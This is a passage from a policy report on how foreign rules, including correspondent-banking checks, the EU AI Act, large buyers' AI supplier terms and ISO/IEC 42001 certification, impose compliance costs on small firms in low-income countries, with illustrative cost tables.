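One remedy is a shared register of verified customer documents, so that each bank doesn't have to collect them again. India's electronic system has made it cheaper for banks there to take on new customers. The African Export-Import Bank launched a register called Mansa in 2018, and more than 400 banks had joined a separate information-sharing network by the end of 2019. Rice and von Peter describe these projects as promising but report no case in which one led a correspondent bank to keep a client. In the Pacific, plans for regional platforms failed, partly because the countries could not align their laws and data protection standards.

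A register reduces the cost of checks but may leave the correspondent just as liable if a check fails. Even if it halved the cost of checking the small client in the example, the correspondent would still lose $15,000 a year.

The other approach is to ask for lighter checks where the risk is low. In February 2025 the FATF (2025) replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its standards, and defined a proportionate measure as one that matches the identified risk and effectively reduces it. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks in lower-risk cases. Supervisors must consider what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that they do not push it to do more than the rules require. Dealing with a customer remotely no longer counts as a sign of higher risk if the bank has suitable safeguards.

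FATF made these changes mainly to help the 1.4 billion people without a bank account, and its announcement does not mention correspondent banking. CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* notes that the accompanying guidance treats access and security as complementary, since people with regulated accounts depend less on unregulated services. The changes will affect correspondents only if banks believe that regulators and prosecutors will follow them. If the changes reduced the chance of a fine over the small client to 1 in 25,000, the correspondent would still lose $10,000 a year, but it would make $15,000 if the register were also in place.

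No study has yet shown that the 2025 change restored any accounts. The decline in relationships had begun to slow by 2024, so the reform cannot explain the whole slowdown. American enforcement also continues. The US Treasury's September 2026 proposal to cut off Banque Misr's Emirati branches would have affected every American correspondent bank, according to Pape. The proposal is at least limited to one bank's branches, which is more precise than avoiding a whole country.

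### Paying a bank to stay

Governments have also tried using public money to make the business worthwhile for correspondent banks. In August 2024 the World Bank approved a Pacific project that will pay a commercial bank to act as a temporary correspondent when a country loses its last one in an important currency. Finding a replacement normally takes six to nine months. Client banks must still meet agreed standards, so the scheme protects a bank whose correspondent leaves because the business is unprofitable, but not one whose own controls are weak.

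Progress has been slow. According to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026), four institutions applied to provide the service and three were shortlisted, but the Forum did not expect to sign a contract until around June 2026. The Forum also has to build a system for checking which banks qualify before it can offer anyone the fallback. Only one of four pilot countries, Samoa, had completed the data for an index that will help decide this.

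Australia has acted faster by supporting its own banks. The OECD's *Safeguarding financial access in the Pacific by engaging Australian banks* describes a government guarantee of up to A$2 billion for ANZ's Pacific business, which runs for ten years from October 2025. ANZ pays a yearly fee for the guarantee and is investing another A$50 million in the region. After Bendigo and Adelaide Bank announced that it would leave Nauru, a treaty between Australia and Nauru led Commonwealth Bank of Australia to open there in 2025. Nauru is the clearest case of a remedy keeping a bank in a small market, although the bank replaced was one operating on the island, not a distant correspondent.

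The guarantee's effect is harder to judge. Devpolicy Blog's *The Pacific Banking Guarantee Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not state what the government is guaranteeing. According to the official explanation, guarantees will cover low-risk business, but nothing in the law requires this. If the business is low-risk, the guarantee should cost taxpayers little. The guarantee ends in 2035, when ANZ will have to decide again whether its Pacific branches earn enough to justify the risk.

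## The EU AI Act and deployers outside Europe

The EU's AI Act can bind a foreign firm directly, even one with no office, staff or software in Europe, because it also covers AI systems whose results people use there. American anti-money-laundering law, by contrast, affects a bank in Tonga mainly through the correspondent bank that holds its dollars. Under the AI Act, a firm's duties depend on what it uses AI for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices and a "high-risk" group that includes software for sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Most of the demanding duties apply to this group.

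### Two firms with the same software

Suppose two firms in the capital of a low-income country rent the same language model to read job applications and rank the candidates. One works for a manufacturer in Germany, and the other for hotels and hospitals in its own city.

Article 2 of the Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) adds providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output is "used in the Union". For example, the Act covers a firm outside the EU that uses AI to produce a ranking for a manufacturer in Germany. Another firm outside the EU that does the same work with the same software has no obligations under the Act if its output is not used in the EU.

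Recital 22, an explanatory passage in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes almost exactly the first firm's position. A company in the EU hires a firm abroad, which runs a high-risk system on data sent from Europe and returns the result. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the rule exists partly to stop companies from avoiding the Act in this way.

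It is less clear whether the Act applies if one of the local firm's customers, say a hotel, forwards a ranking to its parent company in France. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the recital concerns output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that the output is used there. The local firm never intended its ranking to be used in the EU, so the article would cover it but the recital would not.

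The Commission has since interpreted the article more narrowly. Its July 2026 *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a firm under the Act's disclosure rules. Faegre Drinker (2026) expects regulators to rely on these non-binding guidelines. The hotel's email would probably count as incidental. But Slaughter and May warns that firms don't know how to prove that a use is of this kind, since other Commission guidance suggests that banning European use in their terms may not be enough.

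### From the model to the shortlist

The model's developer has the first duties in the chain. Under Article 53, it must give companies that plan to build the model into an AI system enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. It must also publish a summary of its training content, which the local firm can read too. Developers of openly licensed models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model is in the "systemic risk" category, which is meant for the most capable models.

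The Act calls a company a "provider" if it markets an AI system, or puts one into service, under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the Act's requirements. They can often do this assessment themselves. A firm that buys a finished recruitment tool is normally only its deployer and has lighter duties.

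The screening firm rented a general-purpose system instead and wrote its own instructions for ranking candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Slaughter and May calls such a company an "accidental provider" and notes that nobody has settled whether using a general system for a high-risk task is enough to make a company one. If it is, the screening firm would have to document a model that it cannot examine. The firm probably would not also become a provider of the model itself, even if it trained the model further on its own data, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves that status for exceptional cases.

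In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended Article 25, when another company takes over a provider's duties, the original provider must give it sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore add one sentence to its terms of service and leave the screening firm with a provider's duties but without this help.

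The firm would still have the Article 53 documentation. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model supplier, on the information and access it needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles defined in the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish free template contracts, but their use would be voluntary, and a small firm has little power to make a frontier developer sign one.

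A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available on the market there. Under Article 22, the representative checks that the provider has completed the required documents and conformity assessment, keeps the documents for ten years and answers regulators' requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. According to Friedl (2025), a provider that fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and representatives can be fined too.

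Like a correspondent bank, a representative earns a modest fee from a small foreign client and risks a much larger fine. It might refuse firms from countries it knows little about, or charge them more. This is a prediction from the banking case, since the duty to appoint a representative does not yet apply.

The screening firm may avoid this expense because of how Article 22 is worded. The firm keeps its system at home and sends only a ranking to Germany, so on a literal reading it never makes the system available on the EU market. The Act would still apply to the firm because the manufacturer uses the ranking in the EU.

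Deployers' duties are closer to ordinary office work. Article 26 requires the firm to follow the system's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Any input data the firm controls must be relevant and representative. If the firm has reason to think the system is dangerous, the firm must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. The firm must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

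A German regulator would find it hard to inspect or fine a screening firm with no presence in Europe, but could question the manufacturer much more easily. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to write the Act's duties into its contract with the firm or to move the work to a supplier in Europe. Moving the work would exclude the firm even if it had done nothing wrong.

Article 50, the Act's disclosure rule, covers a wider range of systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to the content it generates. If the screening firm offered a chatbot that interviewed applicants in Germany, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that these duties apply to AI systems, not models, and so cover companies that build on another company's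 model. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and many countries were late in setting up their national authorities. The July amendment postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone uses such as recruitment. The table gives the main dates and their effect on the screening firm.

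| Date | What begins | Effect on the screening firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI | Must avoid the banned practices and help staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers | Can get documentation about the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties | A chatbot must identify itself as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | End of a four-month delay in marking content, for systems already on the market | An older tool must now mark its content |
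| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring | Owes a deployer's duties, and perhaps a provider's |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

For now, even the firm with a German customer has very few obligations under the Act. The amendment also relaxed the duty on staff knowledge, so that firms must take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

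Some tools will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This may not help the screening firm much, because its system may never have been on the EU market. The firm would also lose the exemption if replacing the language model counted as a significant change, and firms replace their models often.

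The new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. In September 2026, Slaughter and May reported that the standards were still missing and that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still drafts. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what the Act requires without the standards or final guidelines, but a firm with a dozen employees will probably have to wait for them, which leaves it less time to comply.

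### What compliance might cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost about €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The user of such a system would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These amounts exclude a quality management system, which is the largest expense for a provider starting from nothing. Such a system consists of the written procedures by which a company controls its own work. In a study for the Commission in the same year, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Many large companies already have one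 for other reasons.

The table applies the participation condition to show how much these differences matter. It uses the 2021 estimates and assumes that the screening firm earns 50 cents more on each application from Germany than on local work, and spreads any set-up cost over three years.

| Position of the firm | Yearly cost | Applications needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | €5,000–8,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
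| Deployer and provider, with procedures already in place | €8,000–12,800 | 16,000–26,000 |
| Deployer and provider, with new procedures at the lowest estimate | €144,000–149,000 | 287,000–297,000 |

A small firm with a German customer could afford to be a deployer, but not the full cost of becoming a provider unless it had a very large contract. The meaning of "accidental provider" is unsettled, and how it is interpreted could determine whether the firm keeps that customer.

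The actual costs may be lower, because the estimates assume European wages and much of the cost is staff time, which is cheaper in a low-income country. The July amendment also lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system, previously an option only for the very smallest companies. But costs could also be higher, because the 2021 estimates predate the final text, and the amendment describes the burden so far as "heavier than expected" because standards and authorities were late. If the firm needs a representative, the fee would be extra.

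Like the Kenyan bean growers, the firm need not pay for all of this itself. A software company could act as provider for a hundred small screening firms and spread the cost of documentation and procedures among them. Each firm would then be only a deployer, but it would depend on the software company, much as the growers depended on the exporters who ran their certified groups.

### Do developers apply EU rules everywhere?

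The local firm has no obligations under the Act, but it could still benefit if the developer of its model applied EU rules to every customer, an outcome known as the Brussels effect. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that this effect will be as strong for AI as it was for the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and then had no commercial reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer needs to vary only the documents from one market to another. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

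Iradukunda (2025) sees that exception as the main effect, at least for developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, because separate versions of a model would cost them too much.

The first good test came from the disclosure rules. Anthropic decided to watermark the text its Claude models generate for users worldwide, by slightly changing the models' choice of words, and explicitly linked the decision to the AI Act. Slaughter and May suggests that Anthropic may have applied the change worldwide to save computing power, since running different versions of a model in different regions takes a great deal of it. That motive would still support Iradukunda's argument, which depends on separate versions being expensive.

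A local firm that used Claude would therefore produce watermarked text even though it had no duty to do so. Job applicants in its city would benefit little unless someone there had the tools to detect the watermarks. Many users in richer countries objected to the change, partly because they feared it would make the text worse, although Anthropic says people cannot notice the difference.

Even though separate versions are costly, developers may not follow EU rules everywhere, because they can withhold a feature from Europe, which is much cheaper than running a second version of the model. Slaughter and May expects some companies to delay or cancel European releases for this reason. The local firm would then have the feature without the safeguard.

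In *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (June 2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted that the Act would have a clear worldwide effect on AI in regulated products. Engler also expected most websites and apps to tell users everywhere when they were dealing with AI. For services such as hiring, Engler expected a strong effect on online platforms that operate across borders and little effect on systems built for local use.

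Most of this is still untested, because the duties for hiring and for products have not begun. The watermark partly supports Engler's forecast about disclosure, though Engler meant notices to users, not hidden marks in text. Engler also made the forecast before the rules on general-purpose models were final. Those rules were a late addition to the Act, and they are now the part with the strongest case for a worldwide effect.

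Leicht, another critic cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the conditions that let EU technology rules spread quietly no longer exist. The Act has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against American developers has become politically difficult. The July postponement fits this account. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how organisations use AI, which would put more of the work on deployers.

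The parts of the Act most useful to the local firm's applicants are also the easiest to confine to Europe. The deployer, not the model, provides a trained person to check the ranking and a notice that AI is involved, so the screening firm could provide both for its German customer and omit them for a local hotel. A worldwide change to the model might reduce its bias or errors, but rejected applicants in the firm's own city would still have no one to complain to.

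### Countries that copy the Act

A local firm would have duties at home if its own government copied the Act. Slaughter and May sees similarities to the Act in South Korea's law and Brazil's bill, but notes that the American federal government, Britain and China have chosen lighter rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of provisions were in binding law.

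One paper identifies 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it. Only six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's act. The paper's abstract, however, reports no binding evaluation duty on a model developer outside the EU. This conflicts with the more detailed count, which suggests that South Korea is an exception. Either way, the paper identifies at most one such duty outside the EU.

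Of the 136 provisions, 43 applied to deployers and 40 to providers. Governments have more often borrowed the EU's idea of high-risk uses than its rules for general-purpose models, so a small firm that screens applicants is easier for them to regulate than the foreign developer whose model it rents. Ninety provisions allowed organisations to assess themselves, while 30 allowed or required an independent assessor. Most provisions named a type of test but didn't define a passing result.

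Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers. Both countries' bills would require providers to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, but neither had become law by 30 July 2026. Kenya had other documents on all four subjects studied, from risk assessment to accident reports, but no binding law on any of them, and Nigeria had only proposals.

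Other proposals based on the EU Act have also stalled. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect it to pass in its current form, and one described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU's. Universities, companies and civil society groups had opposed it at public hearings. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

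The sample consists of regionally influential countries and is not meant to represent all countries. The poorest countries probably have even less binding law, although the study did not examine them. Any such law would also need competent inspectors, which Thailand's Q-GAP scheme lacked. The Kenyan bill at least provides for auditors. If local firms could get accredited, they might charge less than foreign ones, as AfriCert did for farm audits.

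A regulator that already supervises an industry can act without a new AI law. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance asking licensed financial companies to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Most poor countries have a central bank, even if they have no AI regulator, so a requirement like this might be the first AI rule faced by a small lender that rents its AI. The lender would have to pay for the review itself or persuade its supplier to commission one that all the supplier's customers could use.

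## Outsourcing firms under their customers' AI requirements

A German manufacturer that hires a screening firm abroad can write its own duties under the AI Act into the contract. Some large companies already set AI terms for all their suppliers, wherever those suppliers are. Contract terms like these matter a great deal to outsourcing firms in countries such as India, the Philippines and Kenya, which write software, answer calls or label training data for customers abroad. These firms resemble the Kenyan vegetable trade more closely than the clinic does, because they sell to the companies that set the requirements. A large outsourcing company is like the exporter, and the small firms it subcontracts to are like the growers.

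### Terms from Microsoft, AT&T and the US government

Microsoft runs a compliance programme for suppliers worldwide that handle its data or use AI in their work for it. A new supplier cannot start work until it has met the requirements, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* web page. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier must declare its compliance once a year and has 90 days to do so. A supplier that provides or runs an AI system must also pay for outside proof, either a letter from an independent assessor or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If a supplier misses the deadline, Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new orders.

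The American telephone company AT&T asks for less proof but restricts suppliers more. In two pages of terms, AT&T (2025) forbids them to use outside tools such as ChatGPT in place of the generative AI tools it has approved. The table compares the two companies' AI terms.

| Subject | Microsoft | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Intended uses, known limits and any changes | AI-assisted work, and any AI that deals directly with customers |
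| Testing | Risk assessment, evidence of accuracy, acceptable error rates | Review of AI output for accuracy and bias |
| Records | Log of failures, false outputs and reported misuse | Entry for each AI system in AT&T's inventory |
| Checks | Independent assessment or ISO/IEC 42001 | AT&T's own risk review |
| Incident notice | As soon as possible, or by any earlier deadline in the contract or privacy law | None in the AI terms |
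| Subcontractors | Supplier must name them and the countries where they handle personal data | Supplier must make them follow the same terms |

AT&T's main contracts may contain audit rights or incident deadlines that its AI terms lack. Other large buyers rely on general supplier codes. Google can audit a supplier's hiring practices, finances and performance, and ask for extra certificates. OpenAI's code, updated in October (OpenAI, 2026), covers a supplier's subcontractors and the supplier's own suppliers further up the chain.

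Some of Microsoft's terms are hard for a small firm to meet because they depend on another company. In its detailed requirements, Microsoft (2026) expects a supplier to have a signed agreement with any AI company it uses that covers liability and incident response, among other things. Microsoft also encourages openness about a model's design and training data. A 20-person firm that rents a model would have to rely on whatever standard terms and documents the developer offers.

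The US government's clause for language models could also affect foreign subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft had a separate flow-down clause for each of the four kinds of firm it covered. An Indian firm that adapted a model for an American contractor would be an "integrator", and one that delivered the finished application to officials would be a "service provider". The draft exempted AI inside common products such as word processors, and AI that was incidental to the purchase. According to PubKGroup, the draft also required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and banned them from training models on government data.

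That draft addressed nationality as well as safety. A version from March 2026 would have banned foreign AI systems. The June draft instead directed contractors to use, as much as possible, models that American companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. Under this rule, an Indian firm could still adapt an American model, but a contractor would have a reason not to let the firm operate one, however good the firm's safety record. Robles reports that the version that took effect in October included some changes that industry groups had requested, so its details may differ.

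### Coders, call centres and labellers

Microsoft's rule on outside proof applies to "publishers", which develop or control an AI system that they supply to Microsoft, and to "deployers", which install or run one. An Indian software firm that builds a chatbot for Microsoft would be a publisher, and a Philippine call centre that operates the chatbot would be a deployer. A Kenyan firm whose staff label images by hand is probably neither, although Microsoft's data rules would still apply to it.

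The call centre's duty is new. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that the March 2026 version of the rules extended the requirement for outside proof to deployers. The same version dropped two of the requirements most directly concerned with how a system behaves. Microsoft no longer requires firms to attack an AI system before release to find its weaknesses (red teaming), or to identify groups of people whom the system might harm or serve badly. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the subject, but Microsoft's guide confirms that deployers need outside proof.

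The rules on outside proof have also become more flexible. Chris Lippert, also of Schellman, wrote that the 2024 version would require suppliers with sensitive uses of AI to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. They can now choose an independent assessment instead.

The hardest rule for the labelling firm may be Microsoft's identity check, which has nothing to do with AI. Suppliers must verify that the person they interview is the same person they hire and assign to Microsoft's work. The worker's address must match both their bank details and the place where any equipment is sent. This is a reasonable defence against impostors, but a firm whose home workers have no bank account or formal address might have to stop assigning them to Microsoft's projects, in which case the firm would keep its contract but some of those workers would lose their jobs.

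A small firm can avoid much of the expense by working inside its customer's systems. A supplier that handles data only on Microsoft's or a Microsoft customer's network can normally declare its own compliance without hiring an assessor, though it would still need outside proof if it provided an AI system. AT&T's approved tools have a similar advantage, since the customer chooses and checks the tool and the supplier only has to use it properly. But a call centre with five such customers might have to train its staff on five tools.

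### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has shown an auditor that it has a system for managing AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the standard's 38 controls, which are grouped under nine objectives. The company must assess its risks, and where an AI system could seriously affect people, it must also assess those effects. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

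If the Philippine call centre's chatbot often misstated the refund rules in Tagalog, an ISO auditor would look for a procedure for finding and correcting such errors, and for records showing that staff follow it. The auditor would not have to ask the chatbot about refunds in Tagalog. The call centre could keep its certificate while the chatbot still gave wrong answers, as long as the company managed the problem as the standard requires.

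A certificate may also cover only part of a company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained one in November 2024 that covers four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models. A software firm does not become certified by renting a model through Bedrock. Microsoft already applies the same principle to security. A company that sells it online software may need a security certificate for that software, and Microsoft will not accept the data centre's certificate instead.

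Microsoft's independent assessment covers more of a system's performance because its checklist includes error rates and evidence of accuracy. However, under Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026), the assessor checks the supplier's own declaration against the supplier's evidence. The supplier must correct every fault before it submits the assessment letter, so Microsoft receives only letters that show no uncorrected faults. The assessor must record any problems found during the assessment in a remarks column, so what Microsoft learns about earlier faults depends on how fully the assessor fills it in. A supplier that submits an ISO certificate instead must still declare that it meets the requirement on error rates, but it doesn't need anyone outside the firm to check those rates.

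One certificate may not satisfy every customer either. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published a separate standard on quality controls for providers of high-risk AI. The think tank CEPA says the new standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but cannot replace it, and that following the new standard will give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only once the European Commission formally recognises it. Large companies can afford to follow both standards, but small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

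### Who can assess a firm in Nairobi

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that nearly all the certified organisations are in the Global North, and that uptake is minimal across sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia.

Part of the reason is a shortage of recognised auditors. The ISO writes the standards, private companies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check whether those companies are competent. The standard for companies that certify AI management appeared only in 2025, and Britain's accreditation body approved its first such company, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its rules for AI, and nearly all the accreditation bodies active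 in this field are in the North.

A Nairobi firm that wants a widely recognised certificate will therefore probably need a foreign certification company. It may have to pay foreign rates, which were more than three times AfriCert's for a farm audit in Kenya.

Microsoft's other option avoids some of this difficulty because the assessors do not have to work for an accredited certification company. They can be accountants affiliated with an international professional body, or hold a qualification from an association such as ISACA, which certifies information security specialists. Schellman reports that Microsoft also no longer limits AI assessments to its preferred assessors. A suitably qualified Kenyan could do the work, perhaps at a lower price.

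The supplier would still choose and pay the assessor, so an assessor who found too many faults might lose the client. Garment audits had the same conflict of interest. Experienced assessors are also scarce, even in rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37 percent of people who identified as algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit.

They argue that skilled auditors appear where someone is willing to pay for audits. They cite a British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, employing more than 12,500 people. If they are right, terms like Microsoft's could help create a similar profession in India or Kenya by giving suppliers a reason to buy assessments. But the suppliers would pay for these assessments, and the smallest might leave the market before local competition brought prices down.

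### What security and privacy rules did to suppliers

Outsourcing firms have dealt with such demands before. Microsoft added its AI requirements late to a supplier programme for data protection and security. A supplier can replace all 18 of the programme's security requirements with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for information security. One of the 18 is a disaster plan that would let an engineer unfamiliar with a critical system restore it within 72 hours. Writing and testing such a plan takes a far larger share of a small firm's time than of a large one's.

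A firm already certified to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse many of its procedures for internal audits, staff responsibilities and corrections, because ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure. That favours large IT exporters whose customers have long asked about security.

Security certification is still much less common than quality management certification. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 worldwide, about one for every 15 under ISO 9001, the general quality standard. Almost any business can use ISO 9001, so the difference does not measure how many firms security rules have excluded. But it suggests that a management standard can be well established, as ISO/IEC 27001 has been since 2005, without becoming routine for ordinary firms.

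The GDPR reached foreign suppliers by requiring European companies to bind by contract any outsourcing firm they send personal data to. The firm needs the customer's permission to use a subcontractor, must impose the same data-protection duties on the subcontractor, and remains liable to the customer if the subcontractor fails to meet them. If the EU does not consider privacy protection in the firm's country adequate, the two sides can sign standard clauses that the European Commission approved in 2021. These clauses save a small firm the expense of drafting its own, but the firm still has to pay for encryption, access controls and staff training.

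Microsoft's data rules show how such liability can discourage a contractor from using small subcontractors. A supplier that handles personal data in its own offices can usually declare its own compliance if none of the data is highly confidential. Microsoft considers the use of subcontractors, including freelancers, a high-risk factor, and a supplier that uses them needs outside proof of compliance, such as certificates for both security and privacy. A medium-sized company in Manila that wanted to send extra work to a 20-person firm in another town might therefore have to pay for an assessment that it could otherwise avoid. It might keep the work in-house instead, and the small firm would lose the contract even though it had not failed any assessment.

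A company that already has the certificates does not face this extra charge. Small subcontractors may therefore find it easier to work for the largest outsourcing companies than for medium-sized ones, just as small Kenyan growers generally did better with large exporters.

### The cost for 20 people and for 20,000

The participation condition shows how much a firm's size matters. Microsoft gives no standard price for an assessment and notes only that the cost varies with the scale and scope of the work. The example below therefore uses invented prices, in US dollars, for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It makes these assumptions:

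- Each employee bills 1,800 hours a year.
- A quarter of those hours are for customers that require the certificate.
- Each of those hours earns $1.50 more, after ordinary costs, than the firm's next best work.
- The small firm pays $30,000 to set up its system and $12,000 a year for upkeep, including staff time.
- The large firm pays $900,000 to set up and $400,000 a year for upkeep.
- Both spread the set-up cost over three years, the usual life of a certificate.

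| | 20 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for customers that require it | 9,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Yearly gain | $13,500 | $13,500,000 |
| Yearly cost | $22,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost per hour of this work | $2.44 | $0.08 |
| Share others must pay | 39% | none |

The large firm has a thousand times as many employees as the small firm, but its yearly cost is only about 32 times as high. It would still join if the cost were ten times what the table shows. The small firm would not, unless a customer, a lead contractor or a government paid 39 percent of the cost.

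The result for the small firm is much more sensitive to the assumptions. If customers that require the certificate took up 41 percent of its hours instead of 25, it would break even without help. It would also join if it had no other work available and stood to lose its full margin of, say, $5 an hour, because it would then keep $45,000 a year by having the certificate. Bangladeshi factories were in a similar position when most of their buyers demanded the same repairs. If a labelling firm earned only 30 cents an hour more from these customers, it would gain $2,700, and others would have to pay 88 percent of the cost.

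The small firm would also need the $30,000 before it earned anything extra, because a new Microsoft supplier cannot begin work until it has complied. A bank or a lead contractor would have to finance the certificate on the strength of the contract.

An independent assessment might be a better choice. If it cost $9,000 a year, including preparation, a small firm with one customer could pay for it out of the $13,500 gain and keep $4,500. If the same hours were divided among three customers and each required its own assessment, the three would cost $27,000. A certificate that all three customers accepted would be cheaper, but at $22,000 it would still cost more than the firm gained. European farmers wanted a single standard to avoid the same kind of duplication when each supermarket had its own code.

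### Sharing a certificate

Small firms could reduce the cost by sharing a certificate, as farmers do. Existing certificates often cover more than one site. The 96,709 security certificates in GlobalSTD's figures cover 179,877 sites, though many of those sites are probably branches of a single organisation. Separate firms sharing a certificate would need a central office with the power to inspect members, make them correct faults and expel those that refused.

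Sixteen firms of 20 people might set up such an office for $80,000 and run it for $48,000 a year, including the audit. If each firm also spent $6,000 to prepare and $3,000 a year on its own records, its total cost would be about $9,700 a year, well below the $13,500 gain. These prices are again invented, but they show how much each firm's cost depends on the size of the group. With nine members, each would pay about $13,300 a year, and with eight, about $14,300, which is more than the gain. A group that had already paid for its set-up could shrink to five members and still cover the yearly upkeep for less than the gain, but it would be unlikely to pay for a new system when the old one needed replacing.

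Inspecting a sample of members would also reveal less than it does in farming. Neighbouring bean growers face similar pests and use similar sprays, so a visit to four farms reveals something about the other twelve. Sixteen software firms might each be building a different product, and an auditor who examined a chatbot would learn little about a program that read medical scans. Group inspection would suit call centres that all used the same chatbot much better. Even there, the group's inspector might need to see confidential customer records, and members might be competing for the same customers.

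Certification through a lead contractor would avoid several of these problems. A large outsourcing company could give a small firm access to its network and approved AI tools, train the firm's staff and include their work in its own certificate. If this cost $5,000 a year for the small firm's 9,000 hours, it would add about 56 cents an hour. The large company would pay this if the small firm were cheaper than its own staff by more than that amount, or if it needed extra workers at short notice.

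The lead contractor would then hold the certificate, as exporters often did in Thailand, and could keep most of the gain by paying the small firm less. It could also save money on supervision by using fewer subcontractors, as some Kenyan exporters did with their growers. A small firm dropped this way would have experience working to the standard but no certificate of its own to show another customer.

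## Hosted frontier models: built-in safeguards and withdrawn access

Proving that it meets a customer's AI terms may cost a small outsourcing firm more than the extra work is worth. A clinic that uses a hosted model gets the developer's safeguards without proving anything, because the safeguards run on the same computers as the model. The developer can also switch the model off from there. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from every customer within hours of receiving a letter from the US government.

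### One safeguard for every customer

Developers train hosted models to refuse some requests. They also filter inputs and outputs and watch accounts for signs of misuse. If a developer spends $20 million a year on these safeguards and has a million business customers, the cost is $20 per customer, which it can recover through its prices. A clinic with 10,000 visits a year that paid a part-time engineer $10,000 a year to do similar work would spend $1 a visit. In the participation condition, hosting brings the clinic's own set-up and upkeep costs for these safeguards close to zero.

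The safeguards around a model can affect who is allowed to use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions of Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to the general public. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.
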